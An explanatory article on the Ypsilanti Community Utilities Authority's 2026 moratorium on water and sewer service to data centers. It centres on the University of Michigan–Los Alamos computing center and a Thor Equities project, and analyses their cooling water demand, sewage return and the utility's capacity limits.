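# The Ypsilanti utility's 2026 moratorium on water and sewer service to data centers

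## The utility, the planned data centers and the April 2026 vote

On April 22, 2026, the board of the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA), a public water and sewer utility in southeastern Michigan, approved a moratorium of at least 12 months on new water and sewer commitments to data centers. Large data centers can need a great deal of water for cooling. During the moratorium, YCUA will study how they would affect its system and its other customers' bills. The vote was unanimous, according to Meerschaert (2026), in *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium*.

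The decision directly concerned two projects planned in YCUA's territory. The University of Michigan (U-M) and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, plan a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township. In neighboring Augusta Township, the developer Thor Equities proposes a data center costing about $1 billion. A week before the vote, Ypsilanti Township's board, which opposes the computing center, asked YCUA for the moratorium.

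### The utility and its board

Act 233 of 1955, the Michigan Legislature's *Municipal Sewage and Water Supply Systems* (1955), lets municipalities set up joint authorities to own, run and borrow for water and sewer systems. The City of Ypsilanti and the Charter Township of Ypsilanti, which are separate local governments, formed one in 1974 by merging their water departments. According to the City of Ypsilanti's *Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority*, the resulting authority (YCUA) buys drinking water from the Great Lakes Water Authority, a regional supplier that began operating in 2016, and resells it to about 120,000 people.

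YCUA's sewer service covers a larger area than its water service. Besides the two founders, YCUA has contracts with townships across eastern Washtenaw County and western Wayne County, including Canton, Plymouth and Northville, which send their sewage through an authority of their own. Water and sewer customers together include a dozen municipalities with almost 328,000 residents. That figure slightly overstates the number of people served, because YCUA serves only parts of some townships, and Salem Township has signed a contract but sends no sewage yet. YCUA's *Service Area* explains that all the sewage goes to a single treatment plant, and that a pressure pipe carries the treated water to the Lower Rouge River in Wayne County. A data center in Ypsilanti Township would therefore share a sewage plant with many more neighbors than it would share water mains with.

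Five commissioners govern the utility. YCUA's *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026), the packet for the April 22 meeting, lists them as Michael Bodary (chair), Gloria Peterson (vice chair), Jon Ichesco (secretary and treasurer), Brenda Stumbo and David Ostrowski. The city appoints Bodary and Ichesco. Stumbo is also the supervisor of Ypsilanti Township, its chief elected official, and Peterson is a township trustee. Luther (Luke) Blackburn runs the utility day to day as executive director.

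### How a utility promises capacity, and how a data center uses it

Engineers measure flow through a water or sewer system in million gallons per day (mgd). Spare capacity is the flow the system could still take on after existing use and the utility's contractual commitments to other communities. Developers usually want a claim on some of that capacity before they build. The claim can be a will-serve letter, which is the utility's written promise to supply a planned development, or a capacity reservation, which is an agreement to set part of the system aside for a future customer. YCUA's moratorium stops both, along with conditional approvals.

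Serving a very large new customer may require bigger pipes or more treatment. If the utility spreads that expense over everyone's bills, existing customers pay part of the cost of serving the new one, which is called a cross-subsidy. But a public utility also has a duty to serve, which is a legal obligation to supply customers in its area without unreasonable discrimination. Most of the argument in Ypsilanti is about the conflict between avoiding a cross-subsidy and meeting that duty.

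The fraction of a data center's water that comes back as sewage, called the return share, depends on the cooling system. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which has to be removed from the building. Evaporative cooling removes it by evaporating water, so much of the supply leaves as vapor and never reaches the sewer. The minerals in the water stay behind and build up, so operators drain some water from the cooling tower, called blowdown, and replace it with fresh water. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid and needs little new water after the first fill. A customer with a low return share can use much of the water mains' capacity while adding little to the sewage treatment plant's load.

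The American Water Works Association, the trade body for water utilities, published a white paper called *Cooling the Cloud* in October 2025, and Blackburn attached it to the April packet. The paper describes hyperscale data centers as ones that a single company typically builds to run internet services on a large scale. This definition depends on the owner and the purpose as much as on size, and YCUA's board adopted the term "hyperscale" without specifying a size.

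### The U-M computing center

The university calls its project a "high-performance computing facility" and objects to the name "data center", which opponents use. Steven Ceccio, the engineering professor who leads the project, told the university's own newspaper, The University Record, in February 2026 that he expected the center to draw around 50 megawatts when it opens and 100 megawatts several years later (*A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility*). He said commercial data centers often use well over 1,000 megawatts, and he compared the full 100 to a modest factory. The World Socialist Web Site's *Ypsilanti utility board halts University of Michigan nuclear weapons data center* (2026), a hostile account from a partisan outlet, compared the same 100 megawatts to the needs of 75,000 to 100,000 homes. The two comparisons are compatible, because a tenth of a very large commercial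 data center's load is still a large load for one township.

Published sizes for the data center differ. 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is Unlawfully Discriminatory* gives 220,000 square feet. The socialist site describes two buildings, a 50,000-square-foot one for unclassified academic work and a 240,000-square-foot federal one for classified research. Ceccio said the project would buy up to 500,000 gallons of water a day from YCUA at full operation.

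Ceccio listed the academic uses as drug discovery, materials science, new treatments for cancer and infectious diseases, and street-by-street flood forecasts. The Los Alamos side would do national security work, some of it classified, which he said includes cyber defense, extreme weather and the power grid. It also includes what he called nuclear stewardship, meaning computer simulation to check that existing warheads remain safe and reliable without test explosions. Opponents suspected that this term was a euphemism. At a university open house on January 29, 2026, someone asked J. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the center would do nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," he replied, according to the socialist site's transcript. One of the two computers planned for the federal section would handle secret weapons data, though "not exclusively". Planet Detroit,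 a local news site, also reports that a Los Alamos official confirmed the weapons research to the student newspaper, The Michigan Daily. Ceccio's account put the rest of the program first, but it is compatible with Fitch's answer, since simulating the stockpile is nuclear weapons work.

The state of Michigan backed the project with a $100 million grant. The university promises 200 permanent jobs, but Ceccio gave that number in an answer about a satellite campus that Los Alamos will open in Ann Arbor, and he didn't say how many of the jobs would be in Ypsilanti Township. One commenter on the interview asked whether township residents would get preference in hiring, and whether the university or the laboratory would make payments in place of property taxes. Another, a U-M employee living in the township, pointed to House Bill 5362, which State Representative Jimmie Wilson Jr. introduced in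 late 2025 to take the state's money back.

Ceccio said the university first tried to build on its campus in Ann Arbor, but its land there lacks adequate access to power lines. It then looked nearby for a site with power, municipal water and light-industrial zoning, which led it to Ypsilanti.

In *Vacant land located at 10221 Textile Road, Ypsilanti Township, Michigan*, Chatas (2024), the university's chief financial officer, asked the regents, who govern U-M, to approve the purchase of 19.82 acres for $1.5 million. They approved it on October 17, 2024. In *10455 and 10635 Textile Road, Ypsilanti Township, Michigan*, Chatas (2025) asked to buy 124.68 adjoining acres at $65,000 per developable acre, or at most about $8.1 million, and the regents agreed on June 12, 2025. Both requests gave the purpose as building "a future computing center", and neither mentioned Los Alamos.

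The larger purchase went through in March 2026. Stumbo learned of it on the afternoon of March 18 from a text message by Chris Kolb, U-M's vice president for government relations, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. The university now controlled about 144 acres near the Huron River but maintained that it had not chosen a site. The University Record's *Site selection for supercomputing center ongoing as U-M purchases parcel* (2026) explained the purchase as a way to keep Textile Road available while U-M also considered the Willow Run complex, an industrial site, at the township's request. The same article cited two open houses and multiple meetings with elected officials as consultation. Residents replied in the comments that two open houses were very few and that the university told local officials things after the fact, a complaint for which Kolb's text message is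 decent evidence.

### The Thor Equities project

Thor's plan differs legally because a private developer does need local zoning approval. Augusta Township's board rezoned the land despite strong local opposition, and township voters were due to vote on the matter in August 2026. MLive, a Michigan news outlet, reported in 2025 that the project could use 1 million gallons of water a day, twice U-M's figure. Augusta was not one of YCUA's founders and gets its water and sewer service from the utility by contract, so a decision by its neighbors' utility could hold up a project that Augusta's board had approved.

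### From the township's objections to a water moratorium

As a public university, U-M is exempt from local zoning, and its computing center needs no approval from Ypsilanti Township. The township turned to the utility because the center needs water and sewer service.

In August 2025 the township's board had already asked U-M and Los Alamos to move the project away from the river to a site near the West Willow neighborhood, by Willow Run airport. At that stage the trustees were arguing over the site and how the university had treated them. On March 3, 2026, Ypsilanti's city council adopted a 365-day moratorium on data centers. Neither project is inside the city, so the vote blocked neither, but Blackburn later cited it as part of the background to YCUA's own vote.

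The township's position hardened after the land deal. At a special meeting on March 31, thirteen days after Kolb's text message, the trustees passed Resolution 2026-05, which opposes a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township, including at Willow Run. *Ypsilanti Township Seeks Utility Pause for Data Centers* (Finch, 2026) reports a unanimous vote after 19 public comments, with Trustee Karen Lovejoy Roe absent. The trustees' reasons focused on nuclear weapons research and the risk of attack, and had little to do with water. They called the center a "Tier 1" high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries, and said it could turn a civilian community into "a potential target zone".

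Two weeks later, on April 15, the trustees held another special meeting and unanimously asked YCUA to pause service to data centers for 12 months while the utility studied its water supply, its sewers and the cost to other customers. Their attorney, Douglas Winters, emphasized the sewers. "Sewer capacity is really finite," he said, and any the data centers used would be unavailable for new housing and businesses. Stumbo told the meeting that "time is of the essence" (Meerschaert, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township asks for YCUA's help to slow down U-M/Los Alamos project*). Residents talked about noise, light, pollution and property values as well as water.

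The request may have been aimed partly at U-M, although Winters said it was not about any particular data center and that resolutions on noise and power use would follow. He blamed the state for rushing through tax breaks that draw data centers to Michigan. The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also reports that YCUA's documents name no single project as the target. There was a reason for a general pause, since the draft that went to YCUA's board mentions continuing inquiries from data center representatives about capacity. But the trustees who asked for the moratorium had voted two weeks earlier to keep one named project out of the township, and they probably still had it in mind.

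YCUA moved fast. At its March 25 meeting the board had transacted no business on data centers, and nobody had come to comment on anything. Blackburn's letter to the board recommending a moratorium carries the date April 16, the day after the township's request, and the resolution he put forward was nearly identical to the township's. (Even the numbers are easy to mix up. The township's request is its Resolution 2026-08, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti Township Board of Trustees special meeting on April 15* (2026), and YCUA's moratorium is Resolution 26-08.)

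### The vote on April 22

On April 21, before the board voted, the university sent YCUA a letter by hand and by email. In it, the university called the proposed moratorium "unlawfully discriminatory" against data centers and said it would pursue "all rights and claims for relief" if the utility did not meet its demands. MLive first reported the letter, and 404 Media later obtained a copy.

About ten residents and Me'Chelle King of the city council spoke at the meeting the next afternoon, all in favor of the moratorium. Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* quotes two of the residents. Leah Mills-Chapman lives in West Willow, near the site where the township had once wanted the project to go. She called the pause a step toward racial and environmental justice in a place that already has foul odors and pollution. The state's screening tool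 ranks the neighborhood in the 85th percentile for pollution exposure and vulnerable residents. Wendy Albers came from Augusta Township, where she opposes the Thor project. "There's no one really protecting us," she said, and she hoped the pause would give other communities time to make their own inquiries.

Two of the five commissioners, Stumbo and Peterson, also sat on the township board that had made the request. Peterson had been on YCUA's board since March 2020, and Stumbo had joined on December 16, 2025, well into the dispute. A party to the dispute with U-M therefore also helped decide the utility's response. Some overlap is natural in a utility that two local governments created, and nobody had hidden it.

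Stumbo warned that "two large data centers could take our capacity just like that," leaving homes and employers without any. Blackburn estimated the treatment plant's excess capacity at 4 to 5 mgd, and U-M and Thor together had been expected to use 1.5 mgd of water, so Stumbo's warning seems too strong for those two projects. He added that the utility's last wastewater master plan dated from 2018 and needed updating, which supports doing a study more than it supports her warning.

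Ichesco, one of the city's two appointees, voted yes with misgivings. He said the utility could probably finish its studies within 12 months, "but there is no guarantee". He also wanted to hold down the cost of litigation, a reasonable worry the day after the university's letter. He reminded his colleagues that "we also represent more than Ypsi and Ypsi Township". Blackburn said the utility would work out which studies it needed and then invite outside experts to bid for them. Neither U-M nor Thor replied to Planet Detroit's requests for comment on the moratorium.

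## Estimating how much water the data centers would use and return

YCUA needs to know how much water each data center would draw from the mains and how much of that would come back as sewage. Both numbers depend on how the operator cools the servers. Published figures vary widely, partly because U-M has not settled on a cooling method.

### How heat and water leave the building

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that data centers are cooled in two stages. The first stage uses air or a closed loop of liquid to move heat from the servers to a heat exchanger elsewhere in the building, and it consumes no water directly. The second stage moves the heat outdoors and may use a lot of water.

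*Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes how heat moves through one evaporative cooling design. Air picks up heat from the servers and passes it to a loop of chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat into a second water circuit, which carries it to a cooling tower. The tower sprays the warm water downward while outside air moves up through the spray. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The rest, now cool, collects at the bottom and flows back to the chiller.

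The tower also loses water as blowdown and as drift, the droplets the moving air carries off. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) reports that drift is typically 0.01% of the water circulating through the tower, small enough for a utility to ignore. Fresh water from the mains, called makeup water, replaces all these losses.

An operator can avoid evaporation by using dry coolers, in which fans blow outside air over coils of warm liquid, as in a car radiator. Oracle (2026) describes its own design, in which coolant runs directly to the chips in a sealed loop. Tankers deliver the first fill, and after that the system has no evaporation or blowdown and doesn't regularly need makeup water. But dry cooling uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less power than air-cooled ones, especially in summer.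 The gap can be much smaller over a whole year. At one company's two sites in Nevada, the mostly dry one used 6 to 10% more total energy for each unit of computing energy.

The phrase "closed loop" can mislead a utility because it may describe only the first stage of cooling. Han and colleagues cite a data center under construction in Indiana that recirculates the same water past its servers. But it has secured 8 million gallons a day from the local system because its second stage evaporates water on the hottest days. U-M's promise of "direct-to-chip" cooling also concerns the first stage, so YCUA can't determine from it how much water the center would need.

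### Where the demand figures come from

In July 2025 Blackburn said the latest projection for the U-M computing center was about 200,000 gallons a day, according to WEMU's *YCUA says proposed U-M data center likely won't strain water system* (2025). Seven months later, Ceccio told The University Record that the center would use 500,000 gallons a day (0.5 mgd) at its "eventual highest operating level". A reader commented that this was more than 1,600 households use. The smaller figure may describe the center's opening phase, since half of the planned 100 megawatts would need about 250,000 gallons a day at Ceccio's rate, but that is a guess. Ceccio didn't say whether his figure was a yearly average or the demand on the hottest day.

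Both figures predate a change of plan. In a July 10, 2026 letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, U-M's president, Grasso (2026), and the director of Los Alamos wrote that they had originally planned evaporative cooling because YCUA had water readily available. They were "now pivoting to and actively exploring" a closed-loop system that would "drastically reduce or eliminate" daily water use for cooling. The letter did not commit to that system, and by the fall the University of Michigan was describing several cooling technologies as still under evaluation, including one that would use reclaimed wastewater. When YCUA's board voted in April, however, the plan before it was evaporative cooling.

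The estimates for Thor are less certain. MLive's figure of 1 mgd dates from 2025. Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news site, later wrote that the project could use 3 mgd but gave no source. One figure might be for an average day and the other for a peak day, or the plan might have grown. Until Thor settles the question in a filing with YCUA, the utility has estimates that differ by a factor of three for the larger of its two possible customers.

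The largest figure in the dispute appears in the draft resolution in YCUA's April packet, which states that data centers "may consume up to 5 million gallons of water per day". *Cooling the Cloud*, the white paper that the resolution cites as its authority, gives the same figure and cites a Washington Post article by Shannon Osaka from April 25, 2023. Mike Shriberg, who directs U-M's Water Center, also uses the figure and compares it to the needs of a city of 50,000 people, but he emphasizes how much data centers differ.

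A newspaper article is thin support for a utility's planning number, though the 8 mgd in Indiana shows that 5 mgd is plausible. The resolution applies the figure too broadly. The white paper attributes it to "some large data centers", but the resolution also applies it to mid-sized data centers and high-performance computing centers. For the U-M computing center, 5 mgd is ten times what the university said it would need.

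### Checking U-M's figure against its electricity use

A utility can test a claimed water demand by dividing it by the electricity the data center would use. The industry's usual measure is liters per kilowatt-hour. For U-M the calculation goes as follows:

- 500,000 gallons is about 1.89 million liters.
- 100 megawatts running for 24 hours is 2.4 million kilowatt-hours.
- 1.89 million divided by 2.4 million is about 0.79 liters per kilowatt-hour.

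This assumes that the center runs at its full 100 megawatts all day, and that the 100 megawatts is its total load, including pumps, fans and chillers. Published values usually count only the electricity that reaches the computing equipment and only the water that evaporates, leaving out what goes to the sewer. Both differences affect comparisons with U-M's figure.

Han and colleagues calculated averages for 2024 from the reports of 12 large operators. Hyperscale companies averaged 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, and colocation companies, which rent space to many customers, averaged 0.65. On the same basis, U-M's 0.79 becomes about 0.67 with the hyperscale group's typical overhead and evaporation, or about 0.84 with the colocation group's. U-M's figure is therefore somewhat above average, but well within the range of 0.06 to 1.36 for individual operators.

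Those averages include many sites that evaporate little or no water, so 0.79 looks low for a data center that relies on evaporation. Evaporating a liter of water removes roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 940,000 gallons a day before any blowdown. One large colocation company in Han and colleagues' data reports using 1.55 liters per kilowatt-hour at its evaporative sites, which is consistent with that calculation. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 mgd of peak capacity, which puts U-M's 0.5 mgd at the bottom of their range.

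The 500,000-gallon figure may be this low because the center would rarely run at 100 megawatts, or because it would cool with outside air for much of the year, which Michigan's climate would allow. But if the figure is a yearly average, the center would need more water on the hottest day, and YCUA has to size its pipes and pumps for that day.

### Summer peaks

A peaking factor is water use on the busiest day divided by use on an average day. For ordinary customers taken together, it is about 1.5 to 2.5. Han and colleagues, using data from Arizona and Oregon, put conventional cooling towers at around 2.2, which is within that range. At that ratio, average use of 500,000 gallons a day would mean about 1.1 million gallons on the peak day.

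Dry coolers that use evaporation in hot weather strain a water system more than their yearly water use suggests. From the monthly bills of a data center with this type of cooling in Iowa, Han and colleagues estimated a peaking factor, the ratio of peak to average demand, of at least 6.45. A data center planned in Wisconsin, where the climate is much like Michigan's, is expected to need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. It would use about 23,000 gallons a day on average, but the requested supply is 700,000 gallons a day, more than 30 times the average.

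The effect of U-M's change of plan on peak water demand depends on which cooling system it chooses. A fully dry system would nearly eliminate both its peak and annual demand. Dry coolers with evaporative help in July could cut its annual use by 90% while barely changing the capacity it asks YCUA to hold for it. The term "closed loop" could describe either system.

The peak is probably less of a problem for the sewers than for the water supply. Blowdown rises with evaporation, so the Wisconsin project's sewage would also peak, at about 15 times its average. But sewers are generally fullest in wet weather, and cooling towers run hardest in hot, dry spells, when other customers are also using more water on their lawns.

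### How much would come back as sewage

The return share of a cooling tower follows from two facts. Apart from drift, all the water that goes in either evaporates or leaves as blowdown:

water supplied = evaporation + blowdown

And evaporation leaves the minerals behind, so in steady operation the blowdown has to carry away all the minerals that arrive with the supply. Operators describe the buildup with a number called cycles of concentration, which is the ratio of dissolved minerals in the tower's water to those in the makeup water. At 5 cycles the blowdown is five times as mineral-rich as the supply, so one-fifth as much of it carries the same minerals. Hence:

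return share = blowdown ÷ water supplied = 1 ÷ cycles of concentration

| Cycles of concentration | Return share | Sewage from 500,000 gallons supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 250,000 gallons a day |
| 3.3 | 30% | 150,000 gallons a day |
| 5 | 20% | 100,000 gallons a day |
| 10 | 10% | 50,000 gallons a day |

The table holds the water supply fixed, but in practice the heat load determines how much water evaporates, and the operator chooses the cycles. To evaporate 400,000 gallons a day, a tower at 2 cycles takes in 800,000 gallons and sends 400,000 to the sewer. At 5 cycles, it takes in 500,000 and sends 100,000 to the sewer. An operator who pays for both water and sewer service therefore has good reason to run at more than 2 cycles, unless the local water is so hard that minerals would coat the equipment.

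Public estimates of how much water the data centers would return differ. Winters, the township's attorney, assumed half would return, and Bridge Michigan attributes the same 50% figure to the utility. It also reports that unnamed experts think 20 to 30% is closer and say YCUA is exaggerating. Joe Sovas, vice president of Matrix Consulting Engineers in Lansing, told Bridge Michigan that even large evaporative systems return an amount "just like the shower and bathroom water that any office would have".

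The unnamed experts' range, which implies 3.3 to 5 cycles, is the most plausible for ordinary operation. Han and colleagues could calculate evaporation for five operators without relying on a standard assumption. Those operators evaporated 72 to 91% of their water, leaving 9 to 28% for the sewer. By comparison, urban homes return 85 to 95% of the water they use.

Still, the capacity that other utilities have promised to data centers gives Winters's 50% figure some support. The Indiana project has an allocation of 4 mgd of sewer capacity for 8 mgd of water, or 50%. The first phase of a planned data center in Virginia gets 0.57 mgd of sewer capacity for 2 mgd of water, or 28%. These allocations are ceilings, which a careful utility sets above the flow it expects. So 50% is defensible as the amount of sewer capacity to reserve for a tower whose operator has documented nothing, but it is probably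 about twice too high as a forecast of the actual flow.

Sovas's claim is right for a sealed, dry system, where the restrooms would be nearly the only source of sewage, but very hard to believe for a cooling tower. If 250 people worked at the U-M computing center and each sent 15 gallons a day down the drain, they would produce under 4,000 gallons of sewage a day. A tower drawing 500,000 gallons a day would have to run at more than 100 cycles to discharge that little, far beyond anything in Han and colleagues' figures. He may have meant that the sewage would be small compared with the water evaporated, which is true, but a utility can't size a sewer from that comparison.

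The resolution says that a data center may consume up to 5 million gallons a day and that this "will require wastewater treatment per each gallon of water", a stronger claim than anyone else in the debate has made. It is wrong for both kinds of cooling, because most of the water in a cooling tower evaporates and a closed loop takes very little water. If "consume" is meant in the technical sense, for water that evaporates or otherwise doesn't come back, none of those gallons would need treatment. Every gallon would return only if the operator ran mains water past the equipment once and then discharged it, which nobody has proposed in Ypsilanti. A tower that drew 5 million gallons a day would probably return 1 to 1.5 million.

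The sewage estimate also depends slightly more on the figure used for Thor's water demand than on the return share. Winters estimated that the two projects could take close to a third of the treatment plant's unallocated 5 mgd. That estimate uses Bridge Michigan's figure of 3 mgd for Thor and a 50% return, which gives 1.75 mgd of sewage. With the older figure of 1 mgd for Thor and a 25% return, the total is under 0.4 mgd. Asking Thor for its expected demand might therefore settle more of the argument than a consultant could.

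### What is in the wastewater, and how warm it is

A treatment plant has to handle the dissolved solids in wastewater as well as its volume. According to the white paper in YCUA's packet, water from data centers typically has a lot of these solids, including sodium and chloride. Reusing water inside the building reduces the discharge but makes it saltier. Raising the cycles of concentration has the same effect. It reduces the volume that the sewers and plant must handle, but for a given amount of water supplied, the weight of minerals reaching the plant stays the same.

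Conventional sewage treatment removes little dissolved salt, so most of the salt in a data center's wastewater would pass through to the Lower Rouge River. Its effect on the river depends on how much it is diluted. The U-M computing center's 100,000 to 150,000 gallons a day would be less than a third of one percent of what the plant can treat, so its minerals would probably not change the river much. Wastewater from a large data center could still corrode a small sewer line, and several data centers together could affect the river more than one would.

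The chemicals that operators add deserve more attention than the salt. Operators treat tower water against scale, corrosion and microbes, and residues of all three treatments end up in the blowdown. A sewage plant depends on living bacteria, so YCUA would want to know which microbe-killing products an operator uses and how strong they still are when they reach the sewer. Glycol, an antifreeze that some closed loops mix with water, could also reach the sewer. These loops discharge nothing from day to day, but an operator may eventually have to drain one for repairs.

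In its resolution, the township raised the concern that data centers would send warmed water to the plant, and the utility's version refers to "thermal discharge" that would need additional treatment. The white paper supports this concern in general terms, since warm and salty discharges can harm river life. But a cooling tower releases heat into the air, so blowdown drained from the basin at the bottom has already cooled. Blowdown would still be warm if the operator drained it from the warm side of the circuit. YCUA can ask where the drain would be.

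Blackburn was more cautious than the resolution his board adopted. He told Bridge Michigan that many questions remained about contaminants and temperature. The resolution says that failing to evaluate the effects "may alter wastewater composition", and that this will increase thermal loads and require treatment beyond the plant's design capacity. The packet contained no measurements or applicant's data to support the claims about thermal loads and treatment.

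### What an applicant should document

Han and colleagues recommend that data centers report their peak water use, which few do. A utility in YCUA's position could reasonably refuse to estimate anything until an applicant had supplied the following in writing:

- The cooling method for both stages, and the outdoor temperature at which any evaporation begins.
- Water demand on an average day, on the peak day and in the peak hour, both at opening and at full size.
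- The electrical load behind each of those figures, with computing power separate from the total.
- The cycles of concentration the operator expects with YCUA's actual water, and the resulting blowdown on average and peak days.
- The temperature of the discharge at the sewer connection, its expected mineral content, and every treatment chemical with its dose.
- The volume and contents of any closed loop, and where the liquid would go if the operator had to drain it.
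- Water for fire protection, listed separately. In one Wisconsin town, a request for 1.2 mgd was first reported as cooling water, and the data center later said it was for fires.
- A year of daily meter readings from a similar data center in a similar climate, if the operator has one.

If the applicant wants to use reclaimed wastewater, as U-M might, the utility also needs to know how salty that water is before it enters the cooling tower. Using reclaimed water would reduce demand on the drinking water supply, but a tower can usually run fewer cycles with saltier water, so a larger share of the water returns to the sewer.

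In the fall of 2026, U-M could not yet have completed the first item on this list. It expects to work on its site design until March 2027, a month before the moratorium's first 12 months end.

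## Checking whether the water and sewer systems have room

A data center in YCUA's territory would depend on two systems with separate limits. YCUA gets drinking water from the Great Lakes Water Authority (GLWA) under a contract that caps how much it can take in a day. Local sewers carry sewage to YCUA's own treatment plant. Public debate has often confused the two limits. U-M cites 8 to 10 mgd of excess drinking water supply, while the township's attorney and YCUA's director cite about 5 mgd of room at the sewage plant, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

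### Drinking water

Ypsilanti Township began buying water in 1972 from Detroit, GLWA's predecessor as regional supplier, to supplement its wells. According to YCUA's history, the township's and the city's own treatment plants had both stopped producing water by 1996. YCUA therefore has no source of its own to use if a new customer needs more water than GLWA has agreed to deliver.

The limit appears in YCUA's drinking-water master plan from August 2018. Three connections bring in GLWA's water, and the contract allows at most 24.1 mgd through them on the busiest day of the year, except in emergencies such as fires. The plan lists demand for the city separately from demand for the township and the neighboring communities that buy water in bulk. Adding the two gives these totals, in mgd:

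| Year | Average day | Busiest day | Room left on the busiest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| 2016 | 10.6 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| 2017 | 10.2 | 16.6 | 7.5 |

The city and the township may have had their busiest days on different dates, in which case the true peak was a little lower and there was a little more room. The figures are old but probably still usable. YCUA's *Drinking Water Revolving Fund Project Plan* (2024) reported that demand had stayed roughly the same since 2018. The utility's later bills are consistent with that, covering an average of about 8.9 mgd from September 2025 through March 2026, mostly outside the lawn-watering season.

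Ceccio's claim that the utility has 8 to 10 mgd of excess supply is therefore about right, though slightly high for the busiest day. He told The University Record that YCUA "has way more capacity than it can actually sell". That is clearly true on an average day, when nearly 14 mgd goes unused. A typical cooling tower that averages 0.5 mgd would need 1.1 mgd on a hot day. Even if the U-M computing center needed that much, it would use about a sixth of the capacity left in 2016, the tightest of the three years.

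YCUA had also told WEMU in July 2025 that the center probably wouldn't strain the water system. *YCUA Commissioners to vote on data center moratorium* (Meerschaert, 2026) reported that by the following April, Blackburn was describing "an evolving and fluid process" and saying the utility had to find out how much strain data centers would add. That change probably had more to do with the sewers and the number of possible customers than with U-M's own demand for water.

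The water system might not have enough room for Thor's data center as well. If Thor averaged 1 mgd and peaked at the same ratio, the two projects would need 3.3 mgd on the busiest day, which is within the remaining capacity. If 3 mgd is Thor's peak, they would need about 4 mgd, which also fits. But if 3 mgd is its average, they would need 7.7 mgd, slightly more than was left in 2016 or 2017. In that case, drinking water would run short before sewage treatment capacity did, although nearly everyone in Ypsilanti has worried about the sewers.

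Ordinary growth will also use some of the spare capacity. YCUA expects water demand to rise about 10% over 20 years. With that increase, a day like the busiest one in 2016 would require 18.9 mgd, leaving 5.2 mgd under the cap.

The storage tanks help with shorter peaks. In the busiest hour, demand reaches a rate of about 24 mgd, compared with an average of about 10 mgd. YCUA's six tanks hold 16.25 million gallons, roughly a day and a half of average use, and operators can draw them down in the evening and refill them overnight. In 2024 YCUA judged that storage adequate for the next 20 years, but its forecast didn't include any data centers. A cooling tower that runs all night in a heat wave would leave less water for refilling the tanks.

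### The Great Lakes Water Authority's position

GLWA supplies about 4 million people in southern Michigan. A spokesperson told Bridge Michigan that it was not considering a moratorium like YCUA's. This is unsurprising, since another few million gallons a day is a small addition for a supplier of that size, but it mildly supports U-M's view that the region has plenty of water.

But GLWA's responsibility ends at the three connections, and YCUA treats its sewage at its own plant, so GLWA's answer does not settle whether YCUA can deliver the water or treat what comes back. If the projects needed more than the contract allows, YCUA would have to negotiate a higher cap with GLWA, and the two would have to check whether GLWA's equipment could supply it. GLWA was already planning to improve its pumping station in Ypsilanti when it produced its *DWRF Project Plan Report* (2021), which included the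 option of replacing that station and another with a new one.

### The sewage plant's rating and its commitments

Winters, the township's attorney, says the plant can treat 51 mgd and that all but 5 mgd is allocated to other communities or users. The first number is consistent with YCUA's rating of 51.2 mgd of "annual average design (daily) flow".

The plant reached that rating in two steps. It opened in 1982 with a capacity of 28.9 mgd and an average flow of about 13 mgd. In 1988 YCUA agreed to take up to 8.7 mgd from the Western Townships Utilities Authority (WTUA), which collects sewage from Canton, Plymouth and Northville townships, and gave WTUA the right to have the plant expanded later. WTUA used that right in 2000, and construction raised the capacity to 45.9 mgd. In 2009 engineers recalculated what each major treatment process could handle, and the state's environmental regulator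 accepted the new figure of 51.2 mgd.

The recalculation added 5.3 mgd, which is close to the 5 mgd that Winters calls unallocated. That may be a coincidence, but if the spare capacity is what the 2009 study added, a new study of the same processes could raise or lower it without any construction.

The plant's actual flow is much lower than its rating. YCUA reports billed sewage in units of 100 cubic feet, or about 748 gallons. Billed sewage for September 2025 through March 2026 averaged 21 mgd, about 41% of the rating. By that measure, the plant has 30 mgd of unused capacity on an average day, six times what Winters and Blackburn say is available.

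The difference is contractual. A community that joins a regional plant reserves a share sized for the homes and businesses it expects to have decades later, and that share stays reserved even while it is unused. WTUA now accounts for 62% of the billed sewage, an average of 13 mgd, and presumably holds rights to much more. YCUA can't sell WTUA's unused share to a data center unless WTUA agrees. In an email to Planet Detroit, which Michigan Public republished, Blackburn estimated 4 to 5 mgd of "excess capacity." He was almost certainly counting only capacity the utility had not promised to anyone. If so, 90% of the plant's capacity is committed, even though more than half is unused.

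The distinction matters especially for Thor. If Augusta Township's contract reserves plant capacity that the township isn't using, Thor's sewage might use that capacity and leave most of the unallocated 5 mgd available. Winters assumes in the calculation that both projects would draw on the unallocated capacity. YCUA could clear this up quickly by publishing each community's allocation and actual flow.

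### Average flow and wet weather

A sewage plant is most likely to fail on days of very high flow, which can't be seen in a yearly average. Rain and groundwater get into sewers through cracked pipes, loose joints and manholes, and in older areas through drains around house foundations. During a storm, the flow can rise to several times its dry-weather level within hours, and the plant has to pass all of it through tanks of a fixed size. If the water moves too fast, the bacteria that treat the sewage don't have time to settle, and they wash out with the treated water. Engineers therefore need a plant's peak daily and hourly flows as well as its average.

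YCUA's bills show the effect of wet weather. Over the last ten Marches, water sales stayed between 7.8 and 8.3 mgd, while billed sewage ranged from 20.8 mgd in 2024 to 27.5 mgd in 2023. Customers' habits can't explain a swing of a third in sewage when water use barely changes. The clearest case is Superior Township, where billed sewage rose 83% from March 2025 to March 2026 while water purchases rose 2%. The township's billed sewage in March 2026 exceeded the water it bought that month. A metering correction could account for part of the jump, but rain or snowmelt is the likelier cause.

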